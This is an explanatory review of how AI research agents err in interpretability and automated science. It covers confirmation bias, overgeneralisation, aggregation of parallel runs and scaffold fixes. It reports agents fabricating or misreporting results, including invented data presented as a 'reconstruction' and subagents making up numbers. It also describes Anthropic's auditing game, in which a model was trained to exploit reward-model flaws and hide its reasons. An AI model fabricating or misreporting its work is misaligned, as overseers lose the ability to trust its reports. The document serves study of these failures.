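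In a less clear-cut example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent was combining the results of several feeding trials, but one paper gave its numbers only in images that the agent's web tool couldn't read. The tool returned a message that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent then estimated them from an assumed baseline and calculated effect sizes with confidence intervals and p-values. It called this a "reconstruction" and used genuine figures for some other data. But a confidence interval describes the uncertainty in measurements, so it can't account for measurements that nobody made. The study describes invented results as rare overall.

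### Do newer models overclaim less?

None of the 2026 studies below repeated Bai and colleagues' tasks with a newer model, and most of the projects in them aren't about interpretability. These studies can show whether newer agents describe their own work more accurately in general, but that is only indirect evidence about circuit analysis.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents on 13 topics in computer science, including interpretability. Each agent wrote 39 papers, which the researchers checked against the code and results. Codex with GPT-5.4 misreported its results or experimental settings in 5% of its papers, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in 31% and Kimi Code with K2.5 in 77%. These models come from different companies, so the comparison is better evidence of differences between agents than of progress over time.

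Codex's low rate of overclaiming came partly from claiming little. Zhang and colleagues judged that 41% of its papers had too little evidence, compared with 26% of Claude Code's. This was often because Codex had presented its papers as pilot studies. An agent can avoid overclaiming by running a small study and describing it honestly, but the result may not be very useful.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) allows comparison of successive models from the same company. Nine agents each tried to write follow-up papers on 15 problems in the physical and computational sciences. A language-model judge then checked whether each paper matched the agent's files. The table gives the results for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, as reported in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026).

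| Model | Papers that passed every integrity check, out of 15 | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |

The newest model from each company did best, though Opus 5 scored slightly below the older Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, was also the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in the OpenAI agents' papers, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking, but the pass rates depend heavily on the judge.

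The improvement in Opus 5.5 may not extend to every number in its papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the source of each reported number in the agent's result files. It found a convincing source for 76% of Astra's numbers and 63% of Sol's, but only 14% of Opus 5.5's. The program misses many numbers that do have a source, though it doesn't seem to miss more for some agents than for others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly, which the judge tends to check, and is less careful with the rest.

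Most of the failures involved misdescribed work rather than cheating. Across all nine agents, 52% of the checks that compare the paper with the code failed, while about 1% of the checks for hard-coded values did. One agent claimed 400 rounds of training but logged 320, and another claimed ten random seeds but had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced a sample of numbers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files as the result of something else. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were of this kind. One agent reported a result from the baseline method as the result of its own method. Another reported 1.57 as a measure of how much extra work a quantum circuit needed, when the only 1.57 in its files was a running time in seconds. In circuit analysis, an agent could make the same error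 by reporting the measured effect of ablating head 9.6 as the effect of ablating head 9.9.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues gave the model the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. Kirgis and colleagues read the agent's code and logs and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. It started with more marketable claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them. When a replication seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error.

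In *Into the Unknown*, no paper by the same model passed every integrity check, but the two studies set different standards. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate misrepresentation, while a paper in *Into the Unknown* could fail because the agent had miscounted its seeds. Kirgis and colleagues had also instructed the main agent to check its subagents' work. It caught five cases in which a subagent had made up or misreported results. None of these reached the final papers, though some might have without that instruction.

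Both reviewers still rejected the papers, partly because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. For one paper, the agent investigated how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables can handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model, and when none worked, it concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A subagent that reviewed the final draft had objected to the same step, pointing out that six failed statistics don't rule out all others.

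A second run on this question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, also ended in an honestly reported negative finding, but the experiments were too small to support it. A negative conclusion can claim too much even when it is modestly worded. An agent studying a circuit would make the same mistake if it ablated six heads one at a time, saw no effect and reported that attention plays no part in the task.

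## The same errors in human interpretability research

Human researchers also run weak tests, generalise from too little and claim more than their evidence supports. Some of the habits researchers use to catch one another's mistakes should therefore work on agents too. Those habits are less likely to catch errors that people rarely make, so it helps to know which errors people and agents share.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

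The standard demonstration of confirmation-seeking tests comes from the psychologist Peter Wason. In 1960 he showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6, told them that the triple obeyed a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. They wrote down a reason for each proposal, and the experimenter told them only whether the triple fit the rule. They could announce a rule at any time, and if it was wrong they could keep going, up to a limit of 45 minutes.

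The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Participants tended to guess a narrower rule first, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and then test it with a triple like 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both the guess and the true rule, so a "yes" is equally likely under both, and twenty more triples like it wouldn't help. The triple 1, 2, 3 fits the true rule but not the guess, so a single "yes" refutes the guess.

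*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Six of the 29 people got the rule right at their first announcement, and 15 of the other 23 found it later. Those six had tried an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their current hypothesis for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the people whose first announcement was wrong.

The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that better tests caused the success. Someone who has already thought of a broader rule has more reason to try 1, 2, 3, so the unusual test may result from having the right idea. Six people is also a small group.

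### What the task shows

Researchers later disputed whether these participants were irrational at all. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha distinguished a positive test, for which the hypothesis predicts "yes", from a negative test, for which it predicts "no". They argued that either kind can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relations, which apply just as well to invented hypotheses about an attention head.

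| The hypothesis is | What the researcher thinks the head does | What it really does | A prompt that could refute the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Copies people's names | Copies the names of people and companies | One about Google and Microsoft |
| Too broad | Copies names in any sentence | Copies names only in active sentences | A passive sentence |
| Partly overlapping with the truth | Copies people's names in any sentence | Copies all names, but only in active sentences | Either of the above |
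| Entirely wrong | Copies only repeated names | Copies only names that occur once | The original sentence about Mary and John |

Wason's task is an example of the first row. Every triple that fits "even numbers going up by two" also fits the true rule, so only a negative test could expose the mistake. When a hypothesis is too broad, only a positive test can expose the mistake. For example, a researcher who thinks that a head copies names in any sentence should try many kinds of sentence containing names. A prompt with no names would be a negative test, and if the head did nothing there, the researcher would learn nothing about the claim.

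So a preference for positive tests isn't necessarily a bias. In circuit analysis, researchers and agents often overstate what a head does, so positive tests may be the ones they need. The problem is choosing positive tests that closely resemble the ones the hypothesis has already passed, such as the same active sentence with new names.

### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to eight language models. They ran three of the models both with and without long reasoning before each answer, making eleven set-ups in total. The hidden rules were new, and each starting triple fitted at least four plausible rules. Over 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple obeyed the rule.

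Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven set-ups proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Reasoning made the three Qwen3 models more successful but didn't raise this ratio. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

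Gemini's 73% is close to the 72% of Wason's participants who eventually found the rule, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The models faced many different rules, and Jhaveri and colleagues counted a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, whereas Wason's participants had to decide when to announce a rule.

Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, partly because language models have very probably read about the original task. In one of their games, the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has up to 20 turns to discover that the rule is "they are animals". The starting words come from a narrower category, here vertebrates, which encourages a hypothesis that is too narrow.

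GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, winning 75% of its 100 games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. The models without extended reasoning ran positive tests 66% to 82% of the time and won 33% to 41% of their games. The link between positive testing and failure held after Bertolazzi and colleagues controlled for overall differences between the models, and wrong feedback didn't explain it. But they had designed the games to reward negative tests, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about tasks where hypotheses tend to be too broad.

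Some games went wrong because of the model's hypotheses, regardless of how it tested them. Models that lost had often proposed hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". At least one such hypothesis appeared in 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost. That figure probably exaggerates the harm, because a lost game runs for all 20 turns and a win ends the game early, so a losing model has more time to run out of sensible ideas.

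The two studies give fairly good evidence that language models, like people, tend to test cases their hypothesis covers when they should test cases outside it. Both studies predate the strongest current models, and neither involved explaining a neural network.

### Labels that fitted one dataset

Human interpretability researchers have published explanations that held only for the data they examined. The best-known warning about this error is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues. They read the sentences that most activated a neuron in each of several datasets and found that the same neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and a quite different one in another.

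The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly might all be about football scores in a collection of news stories, and all about quantities of flour in a collection of recipes. Both descriptions of the sentences would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat either theme as the neuron's meaning. A researcher who had only the news stories couldn't discover this mistake by reading more of them.

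People can misread attention heads in a similar way. In the published IOI circuit for Pythia-160M, head 2.6 is labeled a "previous-token" head, one that copies information from each token to the next. Haklay and colleagues included this label in their answer key. Their agent didn't consistently find this behavior, so they ran the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary writing. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases (about 34% to 50%, allowing for sampling error).

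The head clearly has some preference for the previous token, since a head that chose at random among dozens of earlier tokens would rarely pick it. The label may also be accurate for the IOI sentences the human researchers based it on. But "previous-token head" sounds like a description of how the head behaves on all text, and nearly any text would have served as a positive test of that description.

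The case also shows people trusting a label. Haklay and colleagues took the published role as correct until an agent disagreed with it .

### Forty value fetchers

The entity-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B contains a larger example. Human researchers put 40 heads in one group, the "value fetchers", which are supposed to find the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. Both the agent and the one-shot version described several of these heads differently. Haklay and colleagues then ran three checks on all 40 heads, using 500 prompts.

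The first check counts how often the head attends most to the right object. The second applies the logit lens to the head's output and counts how often a wrong object from the prompt ranks first. The third patches in the head's value from another prompt and counts how often this raises the probability of the right object by at least 1%, which would suggest that the head had been interfering with the correct prediction. Five of the heads show the range of results.

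| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output favours a wrong object | Patching helps the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| 29.7 | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |

Head 18.3 behaves as its label predicts. Head 24.5 attends to the right object about as often as expected by chance among seven objects, and its output points to a wrong one two thirds of the time. Only 12 of the 40 heads attend most to the right object in more than half of the prompts.

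The first two checks are observational, and the causal check supports the published account more than they do. Even for head 24.5, patching helped the right answer in only 18% of prompts. But this check counts only the prompts where patching helped, so it can't distinguish a head that the network depends on from one that makes no difference.

The label "value fetcher" may describe what the group does together without describing each head. An agent asked to explain head 24.5 alone would be right to give it a different role, and a reader who applied the group's label to that head would be overgeneralising.

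### Missing code and a broken notebook

The ten human projects that MechEvalAgent examined had faults in execution as well as interpretation. One, by Gandikota and colleagues (2024), proposes a method for removing a concept from a language model. The paper reports what probes could still find in the model's activations and how well the method withstood attacks, but Bai and colleagues found no code in the repository for training the probes or running the attacks. Another project, by Prakash and colleagues (2025), studies how language models keep track of what characters in a story believe. One of its notebooks wouldn't open because the file was missing closing brackets.

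Code missing from a public repository is much weaker evidence that an experiment was never run than code missing from an agent's submission. Human researchers choose what to put in a public repository, and they may have run the attacks without uploading the script. The agent had to submit its code, so a step missing from it is more likely to be one the agent didn't take. Missing code in human research still matters because readers can't check the result.

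The comparison also favours the human projects in other ways. They had been selected for publication, while the agent's 20 projects had passed no such selection. Papers also usually omit steps that the researchers planned but dropped, while the agent's dropped steps could still appear in its separate plan.

All the failures on generalisability, meaning whether a finding or method carries over to a new model or new data, were in the human projects. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code that the researchers wrote for particular architectures. The agent's tasks weren't tied to an architecture in the same way, so the result doesn't show that agents generalise more carefully.

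### Four human teams and one hidden goal

People and an agent have both played the auditing game in which Anthropic trained a model to have a secret goal. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the human version. Researchers first taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, which score answers during training, have 52 flaws, all of them invented. One was that reward models give high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it, even an omelette. The researchers then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide its reasons. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, which is evidence that it was pursuing high scores in general.

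Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After they had explored freely, Anthropic told each team about one of the odd behaviours and asked for its root cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams gave the right answer by finding the small part of the training data that describes the flaws. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

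The fastest team found the data in 90 minutes with one researcher. It gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the SAE features that activated. Anthropic's researchers were astonished at first, because the SAE seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. Then they considered a simpler explanation, that the sentence just resembled other text about badly behaved AI. They ran a semantic search of the training data with the same sentence, without using the model's activations, and found the documents equally well.

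Here the researchers caught a weakness in their own test. The SAE search was about as likely to succeed under either explanation, so they looked for a case in which the two would lead to different results. Searching the data for the chocolate omelette recipe would return only more recipes. But they found that some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were about flaws in reward models, and switching these features on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear.

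Three of the four teams succeeded, which looks much better than the 13% success rate that Anthropic's investigator agent later achieved alone, or the 42% it achieved with pooled findings. The size of the gap is hard to judge because, with only four teams, a 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also differed in what they could use, and Anthropic advises against strong conclusions even about how they performed relative to one another.

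The two versions of the game may not have been equally hard either. Each human team had several people, who could disagree and divide the work, and each team was given a known behaviour as a hint. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the agent got such a hint. The agent's developers could refine it on the same game, while the human players had one attempt.

### Error by error

For most of the errors, there are documented cases on both sides, but very few rates that anyone could compare.

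| Error | Human cases | Agent cases | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an answer | Auditors who know a game's solution | Claude Opus 4.1 on the IOI circuit | Harder to detect in agents |
| Fixing on an early idea | Wason's participants | AuditBench agents that followed Petri's leads | Probably shared, but no human rate in interpretability |
| Trusting labels | Head 2.6 in an answer key | Agents misled by NLA descriptions | Shared |
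| Treating correlation as cause | No count | Claude Code, with no intervention in 16 of 31 tasks | Unknown |
| Running weak tests | Wason's participants, the subspace illusion | HYVE's weaker plans | Shared |
| Generalising too far | The BERT neurons, head 2.6 | One translation task reported as several | Shared |
| Overclaiming | Group roles that don't fit every head | "Strongly supports" for a circuit that failed | Shared, relative rates unknown |
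| Losing track of a long investigation | No count | Anthropic's investigator | Seems particular to agents |
| Repeating one blind spot across copies | No count | 20 of 20 reports without error bars | Seems particular to agents |

People, like agents, can recall an answer instead of working it out. Anthropic points out that a person can't play the same auditing game twice, because the first game gives away the solution. But an experimenter can usually recruit people who haven't seen the solution, and can ask them whether they have. If a model doesn't mention having seen the answer, or denies it, that isn't good evidence that it hasn't. Memory is therefore a larger threat to a test of agents than to a test of people.

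The evidence that agents are worse than people at keeping track of a long investigation is a judgement by Anthropic's researchers, who built an agent and had watched people do the same job. They give it as a reason not to treat agents as stand-ins for human auditors. This is plausible, but they don't report how often the agent lost its place, and people forget things too. A human researcher who returns to a project after a month will probably reread a notebook, but an agent may not reread its log.

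Copies of one agent also tend to have the same weaknesses. In Bai and colleagues' study, all 20 of the agent's reports lacked error bars, while the human projects varied, so the omissions probably reflect one shared habit rather than separate lapses.

Pooling copies doesn't necessarily cure this. If each run of Anthropic's investigator has a 13% chance of winning, the chance that at least one of four runs wins is

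1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43,

which is almost exactly the pooled success rate. With 20 runs, it would be 94%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of copies, but if "many" means many more than four, the right answer was often somewhere among the findings and the outer loop failed to pick it out. That could easily happen if most of the losing copies agreed on the same wrong answer.

Human researchers also share blind spots, because they read the same papers, learn from the same tutorials and use the same software. But they make at least some choices differently. Miller and colleagues found that circuit studies use a variety of ablation methods, which makes the studies hard to compare but also makes it less likely that one bad choice affects them all. Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of different human teams are correlated, so the contrast with copies of an agent is based as much on plausibility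 as on data.

Causal claims are the largest gap in the comparison with people. It is easy to find human methods that mistake a signal that can be read from a model for one the model uses, but there is no human figure to compare with Claude Code's. Test plans also lack a human baseline because Khan and colleagues' raters did not score any plans written by people, so the models' scores could be above or below the human standard. Human experts have competed directly with an agent on feature labels, but their lower scores may reflect the scoring method more than the quality of the labels.

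AgenticInterpBench would suit a fair comparison between human researchers and HYVE, because few people know its answers and those answers don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The researchers could receive the same components, tools and three-hypothesis limit as HYVE, and raters could score both sets of plans and descriptions without knowing who wrote them. The circuits are small enough that a person might finish several in a day.

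## Structuring an investigation against these errors

Some of an agent's errors come from how its investigation is organised. It may follow a single line of inquiry, consider one hypothesis at a time, test it on similar prompts and stop when its confidence is high. A scaffold can change all of this without changing the underlying language model. Developers have tried several such changes but have measured the effects of only a few separately from the rest of the system.

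### Pooling many investigations

Running many copies of Anthropic's investigator and having an outer agent combine their findings raised the share of games won from 13% to 42%. If one copy keeps pursuing a false lead, such as bottled water, the others can still find the hidden goal.

According to Wyatt Boyer's notes for an October 2025 reading group on Anthropic's full study, the outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports, and a single run took three to eight hours. If these notes, a secondary source, are right, each pooled answer took 30 to 80 hours of agent time.

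If each run succeeds independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75,

compared with 0.43 for four runs. Ten reports would therefore contain the right answer about three quarters of the time, yet the outer agent won only 42% of its games. It must have missed the answer in a good share of the cases where a report contained it.

Recognising the right answer is hard because most of the reports are wrong. Among ten independent reports, exactly one would be right 37% of the time, and two or more would be right 38% of the time. If no two wrong reports named the same goal, an outer agent could choose the goal that appears more than once and win 38% of its games. That is close to the pooled result of 42%, so the outer agent could have achieved it without being a good judge of evidence. The outer agent may also have continued the investigation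 after reading the reports, in which case some of the gain came from its own work.

### Copies that fail in the same places

This calculation is reasonable for repeated runs on one target, because the copies start from the same state and differ only by chance. It can be badly wrong when the success rate is an average over several targets, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same targets.

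Averaging success rates across behaviours can exaggerate the benefit of repeated runs. In AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.), an agent using chat alone found the hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found the opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one target. At these rates, four runs would almost always find the first behaviour but would find the second only 23% of the time, for an average of 61%. Calculating from the average single-run rate of 50% would instead give 94%. The true figure is lower because most of the extra runs would rediscover something that one run had already found.

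*Putnam 2025* offers an example from mathematics.

*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes an agent that used subagents to work on problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. The agent assigned more than 80 subagents to one hard problem and 91 to another, but many of them attacked the same difficulty without a fundamentally new approach. Running on the same model may not be the only reason, because the agent also wrote the proof strategies in the subagents' prompts.

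Shared weaknesses also make agreement between copies of an agent less informative. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of misreading an attention head in the same way. If the errors were independent, all five of five copies would make this mistake about 0.2% of the time. If the error comes from a tendency they share, all five could make it up to 30% of the time.

### Choosing between reports

An outer agent therefore needs to weigh the evidence from parallel runs rather than take a vote. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes the instruction "count evidence, not trajectories" for an agent that combines such runs, though on tasks outside interpretability. Under this rule, one clear tool result can outweigh many runs that reached another answer by reasoning alone.

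This rule would help with a backup head such as L16H1 in Llama-3-8B. Suppose nine agents ablate the head alone, see no drop in accuracy and call it redundant. A tenth ablates it while suppressing the other two carriers of C, and accuracy falls from 41% to 12%. If the agents voted, they would dismiss the head, but all ten results are consistent with it being a backup.

The same instructions treat tool results as ground truth, which is risky in circuit analysis. An agent that patches the wrong token gets a precise number that doesn't test its hypothesis. The outer agent would have to check what each experiment did before relying on its result.

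Haklay and colleagues suggest another way to choose between runs when nobody knows the right answer. Their silhouette score is higher when an agent groups together heads that can be swapped with little effect on the network. To check the score, they ranked different groupings of the same circuit by score and by similarity to the published groupings, then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs of groupings that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

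| Circuit | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.74 | 87% |
| Acronyms | 0.51 | 75% |
| Entity tracking | 0.38 | 69% |
| Coloured objects | 0.32 | 66% |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 52% |

Choosing the grouping with the highest score would work well for IOI in GPT-2 small, but it would be no better than chance for IOI in Pythia-160M. The score also doesn't depend on the agent's descriptions, so it can't distinguish two reports that group the heads identically but explain them differently.

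### HYVE's separate stages

HYVE's stages target several errors within a single run. Observing a component first should discourage hypotheses based on memory or the task alone, and requiring an intervention guards against relying on a correlation. Feeding refuted claims back to the agent makes it less likely to repeat them.

HYVE also withholds the role categories until the end. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that showing them earlier might produce descriptions closer to the benchmark's wording, but someone investigating an unfamiliar circuit wouldn't have such a list.

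The observation and validation stages were removed one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Without observation, the agent starts with a hypothesis and then tests it. When validation is removed instead, the agent uses its first hypothesis in the final explanation without testing it. The table shows how often the agent correctly described the task of the whole circuit.

| Model | Full HYVE | Without observation | Without validation |
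|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Every result fell, as expected, by 1 to 18 percentage points. But the benchmark has only 84 tasks, so one point is slightly less than one task. The drops for GPT-5.4 and Qwen amount to between one and about three tasks, which could easily be chance. If the conditions were independent samples, a drop for Claude or Gemini would have to be roughly 13 points before chance became unlikely. Two of their four drops are that large: Claude's 18 points without observation and Gemini's 14 without validation. Every condition used the same tasks, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this estimate assumes.

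For single components, the full system also did better in 14 of 16 comparisons of role tags and descriptions. In the other two, GPT-5.4 wrote slightly better descriptions without observation, and Qwen chose slightly better tags without validation.

Qwen may have gained little from validation because so much of its test code failed. Only 46% of its code ran without error when it just had to validate, compared with 85% when it just had to observe. For Claude, the figure was 94% in both cases.

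Claude Code described tasks just as accurately without any fixed stages, so it is less obvious why removing a stage would make HYVE's task descriptions worse. This is possibly because HYVE writes its summary partly from its component hypotheses, so worse hypotheses can make the summary less accurate. In that case, the drops measure how much HYVE depends on its own stages, which may be more than an unstructured agent would gain from adding them.

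Accuracy also understates the value of validation. Khan and colleagues describe the version without validation as "a *diagnostic ablation only*", because an agent that guesses correctly still has no causal evidence for its explanation. They don't report a version that shows the role categories from the start, or one that hides refuted hypotheses from the next round, so the effects of those two design choices are unknown.

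### Three to five hypotheses in every round

HYVE's agent proposes one hypothesis at a time, while Haklay and colleagues require theirs to write three to five in every round. Their agent took an average of 4.5 rounds per component, so it would have written about 14 to 23 hypotheses for each, including repeats.

The same agent was not tested without this requirement, so the requirement's effect is unknown. The one-shot version did about equally well, but it also couldn't design experiments, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the requirement.

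A list of hypotheses is useful only if the agent chooses experiments that distinguish them. When Haklay and colleagues' agent tested whether name order matters to head 9.9, two of its hypotheses predicted the same result. A scaffold could prevent this by making the agent write down what each hypothesis predicts before running an experiment. For a head that attends to the second "John" in the IOI sentence, the predictions might be:

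| Hypothesis | If the agent ablates the head | If it patches in the head's output from a sentence where Tom gives Anna a drink |
|---|---|---|
| The head copies "John" to the output | The score for "John" falls | The score for "Tom" rises |
| It tells later heads to avoid "John" | The score for "John" rises | The score for "John" rises |
| It tells later heads to avoid the second name | The score for "John" rises | Nothing changes |

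In the patching experiment, Anna's name comes first, as Mary's does in the original. Ablation can rule out the first hypothesis but can't distinguish between the other two, while the patch would give a different result under each. If every prediction in a column were the same, the agent would need another experiment.

### When to stop and what to remember

An agent can still settle on an early answer by stopping too soon. Haklay and colleagues let their agent decide when it has finished, and HYVE moves on as soon as a test supports a hypothesis. AuditBench's scaffold instead keeps prompting the agent to continue until it has written 25,000 tokens. The longer search can still be narrow, since many of AuditBench's agents used their probes on Petri's misleading suggestions.

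*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) compares two remedies for early stopping in another field. Its agent tended to accept the first mechanism that looked defensible and write a report after one shallow pass. A prompt paragraph encouraging it to borrow mechanisms from other fields changed its starting point, but it still stopped after one pass. An external loop worked better in the two runs where the paper documents this effect. In one of them, the loop rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try new combinations. The agent still kept the baseline, so the extra search didn't push it into claiming a discovery. Two runs can't show how often this would help, but they suggest that the agent alone shouldn't decide when to stop.

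Sheshadri and colleagues give their agent a directory of candidate behaviours, which serves as its memory. The directory could keep neglected ideas available, or it could keep drawing the agent back to its first idea. All the tool comparisons used the same basic agent, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

The scaffold in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) can archive and clear the agents' histories and memory at regular intervals, keeping only the best program found so far, so that old context doesn't bias later work. A circuit investigation has no single best program, but a scaffold could keep the measurements and delete the agent's interpretations of them. The agent would then have to explain the evidence afresh, but it wouldn't have to repeat every experiment. It might also return to an idea that it had rejected for good reasons, unless the record included the result that refuted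 it.

### Prompts from an auxiliary model

AuditBench most clearly measures the effect of a broader search. With its scaffolded tools, the investigator can give a hint in ordinary language, and an auxiliary model writes a varied set of prompts. The tool runs them all on the target model and returns each prompt with its output, so the investigator doesn't have to think of each prompt or decide to call the tool again.

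Sheshadri and colleagues built scaffolded versions of text completion, prefilling and user sampling. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. With the ordinary versions of these tools, the agent succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, about the same as with chat alone (35.5%). With the scaffolded versions, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling. The earlier blog post gives about 37% for chat alone and more than 50% for the best scaffolded tools.

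User sampling can expose a behaviour that ordinary questions miss by varying who is speaking. One target praises only Anthropic researchers, and an agent that can only chat with it rarely notices. When the scaffolded tool had the target write messages from many users, some of the users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

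The gains depend heavily on how the target learned its behaviour. Among targets trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Half of the targets learned from documents, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on those that learned from conversations. The tool may work so well on document-trained targets because it has them continue raw text, which resembles the documents. On the hardest group, targets trained on conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

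The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of prompt variety. A scaffolded tool gives the agent more of the target's output per call, and this output doesn't count towards the 25,000-token limit, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more text. Sheshadri and colleagues could separate the effect of variety from that of volume by returning the same number of outputs from near-identical prompts. They also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 targets, which may slightly inflate the overall rates.

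A similar tool for circuit analysis could generate IOI sentences in the passive voice, with three people, or with both names repeated, and return a head's attention pattern and patching effect for each. This would address the error of generalising from a few prompts more directly than asking the agent to be thorough. The auxiliary model should preferably not see the agent's hypothesis, because a hint such as "find more sentences where the head copies a name" could narrow the search again.

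### Fixing predictions and rivals in advance

Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister a study by recording their prediction and planned analysis before they see the data. This keeps them from presenting whatever result they get as the one they expected. A circuit agent could do the same by recording the prompts, the type of ablation and the result that would count against its hypothesis before it runs an experiment. This would also keep it from trying five ablations and reporting only the one that worked.

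For L16H1, a useful recorded prediction might be "Removing this head alone will lower accuracy by less than 2 points, but removing it while L15H3 and L15H31 are suppressed will lower it by at least 10." The second part would be false if the head did nothing, and the first part would probably be false if the head were a main carrier of C. "Accuracy will change" would be a poor prediction because it is consistent with many rival hypotheses.

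HYVE comes close to this procedure, since its agent has to write a validation plan before the code that carries it out. But the same model makes the prediction, tests it and judges the result. The ablation without validation removes both the prediction and the experiment, so it can't show whether writing the prediction first makes a difference. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* sets out a research agenda for a system that would predict the side effects of an intervention before changing a model and check those predictions afterwards.

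Another option is to assign rival hypotheses to different agents, so that no agent has to argue against its own idea. The parallel workers in *The Agentic Scientist* explore different hypotheses in separate workspaces, although they share their conclusions after each cycle. Sharing avoids duplicated work, but it could let one worker's early mistake influence the others.

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a system for research questions in which each branch of the search pursues its own hypothesis. Another agent compares how directly and reliably the evidence supports each hypothesis, looks for conflicts between branches, and gives reasons for rejecting the weaker hypotheses. If the evidence can't distinguish between them, the agent writes refined hypotheses for another round.

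In the network that computes the running fraction of x's, for example, one branch could argue that head L1H2 attends equally to every token, and another that it attends more to the x's. Both would report that the head's output rises with the share of x's. The comparing agent should notice that this result doesn't favor either hypothesis and ask for the attention weights.

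## Critics and re-execution as checks

Even a well-organised investigation can end in a wrong report, so a second agent can be useful as a checker. The errors it can find depend largely on whether it has the report alone, the report and its code, or the results of rerunning that code.

### Report, code and re-run

Suppose an agent writes that ablation confirms the role of head 9.9, but it never ran an ablation. To discover this, a checker needs the code as well as the report, so that it can look for the ablation.

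Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much code and logs help Gemini 2.5 Flash detect four faults, such as test data leaking into training, in machine-learning projects by research agents. For each fault they used 200 projects, half of which had it. The model was right 51.4% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the code and logs, although it never ran anything.

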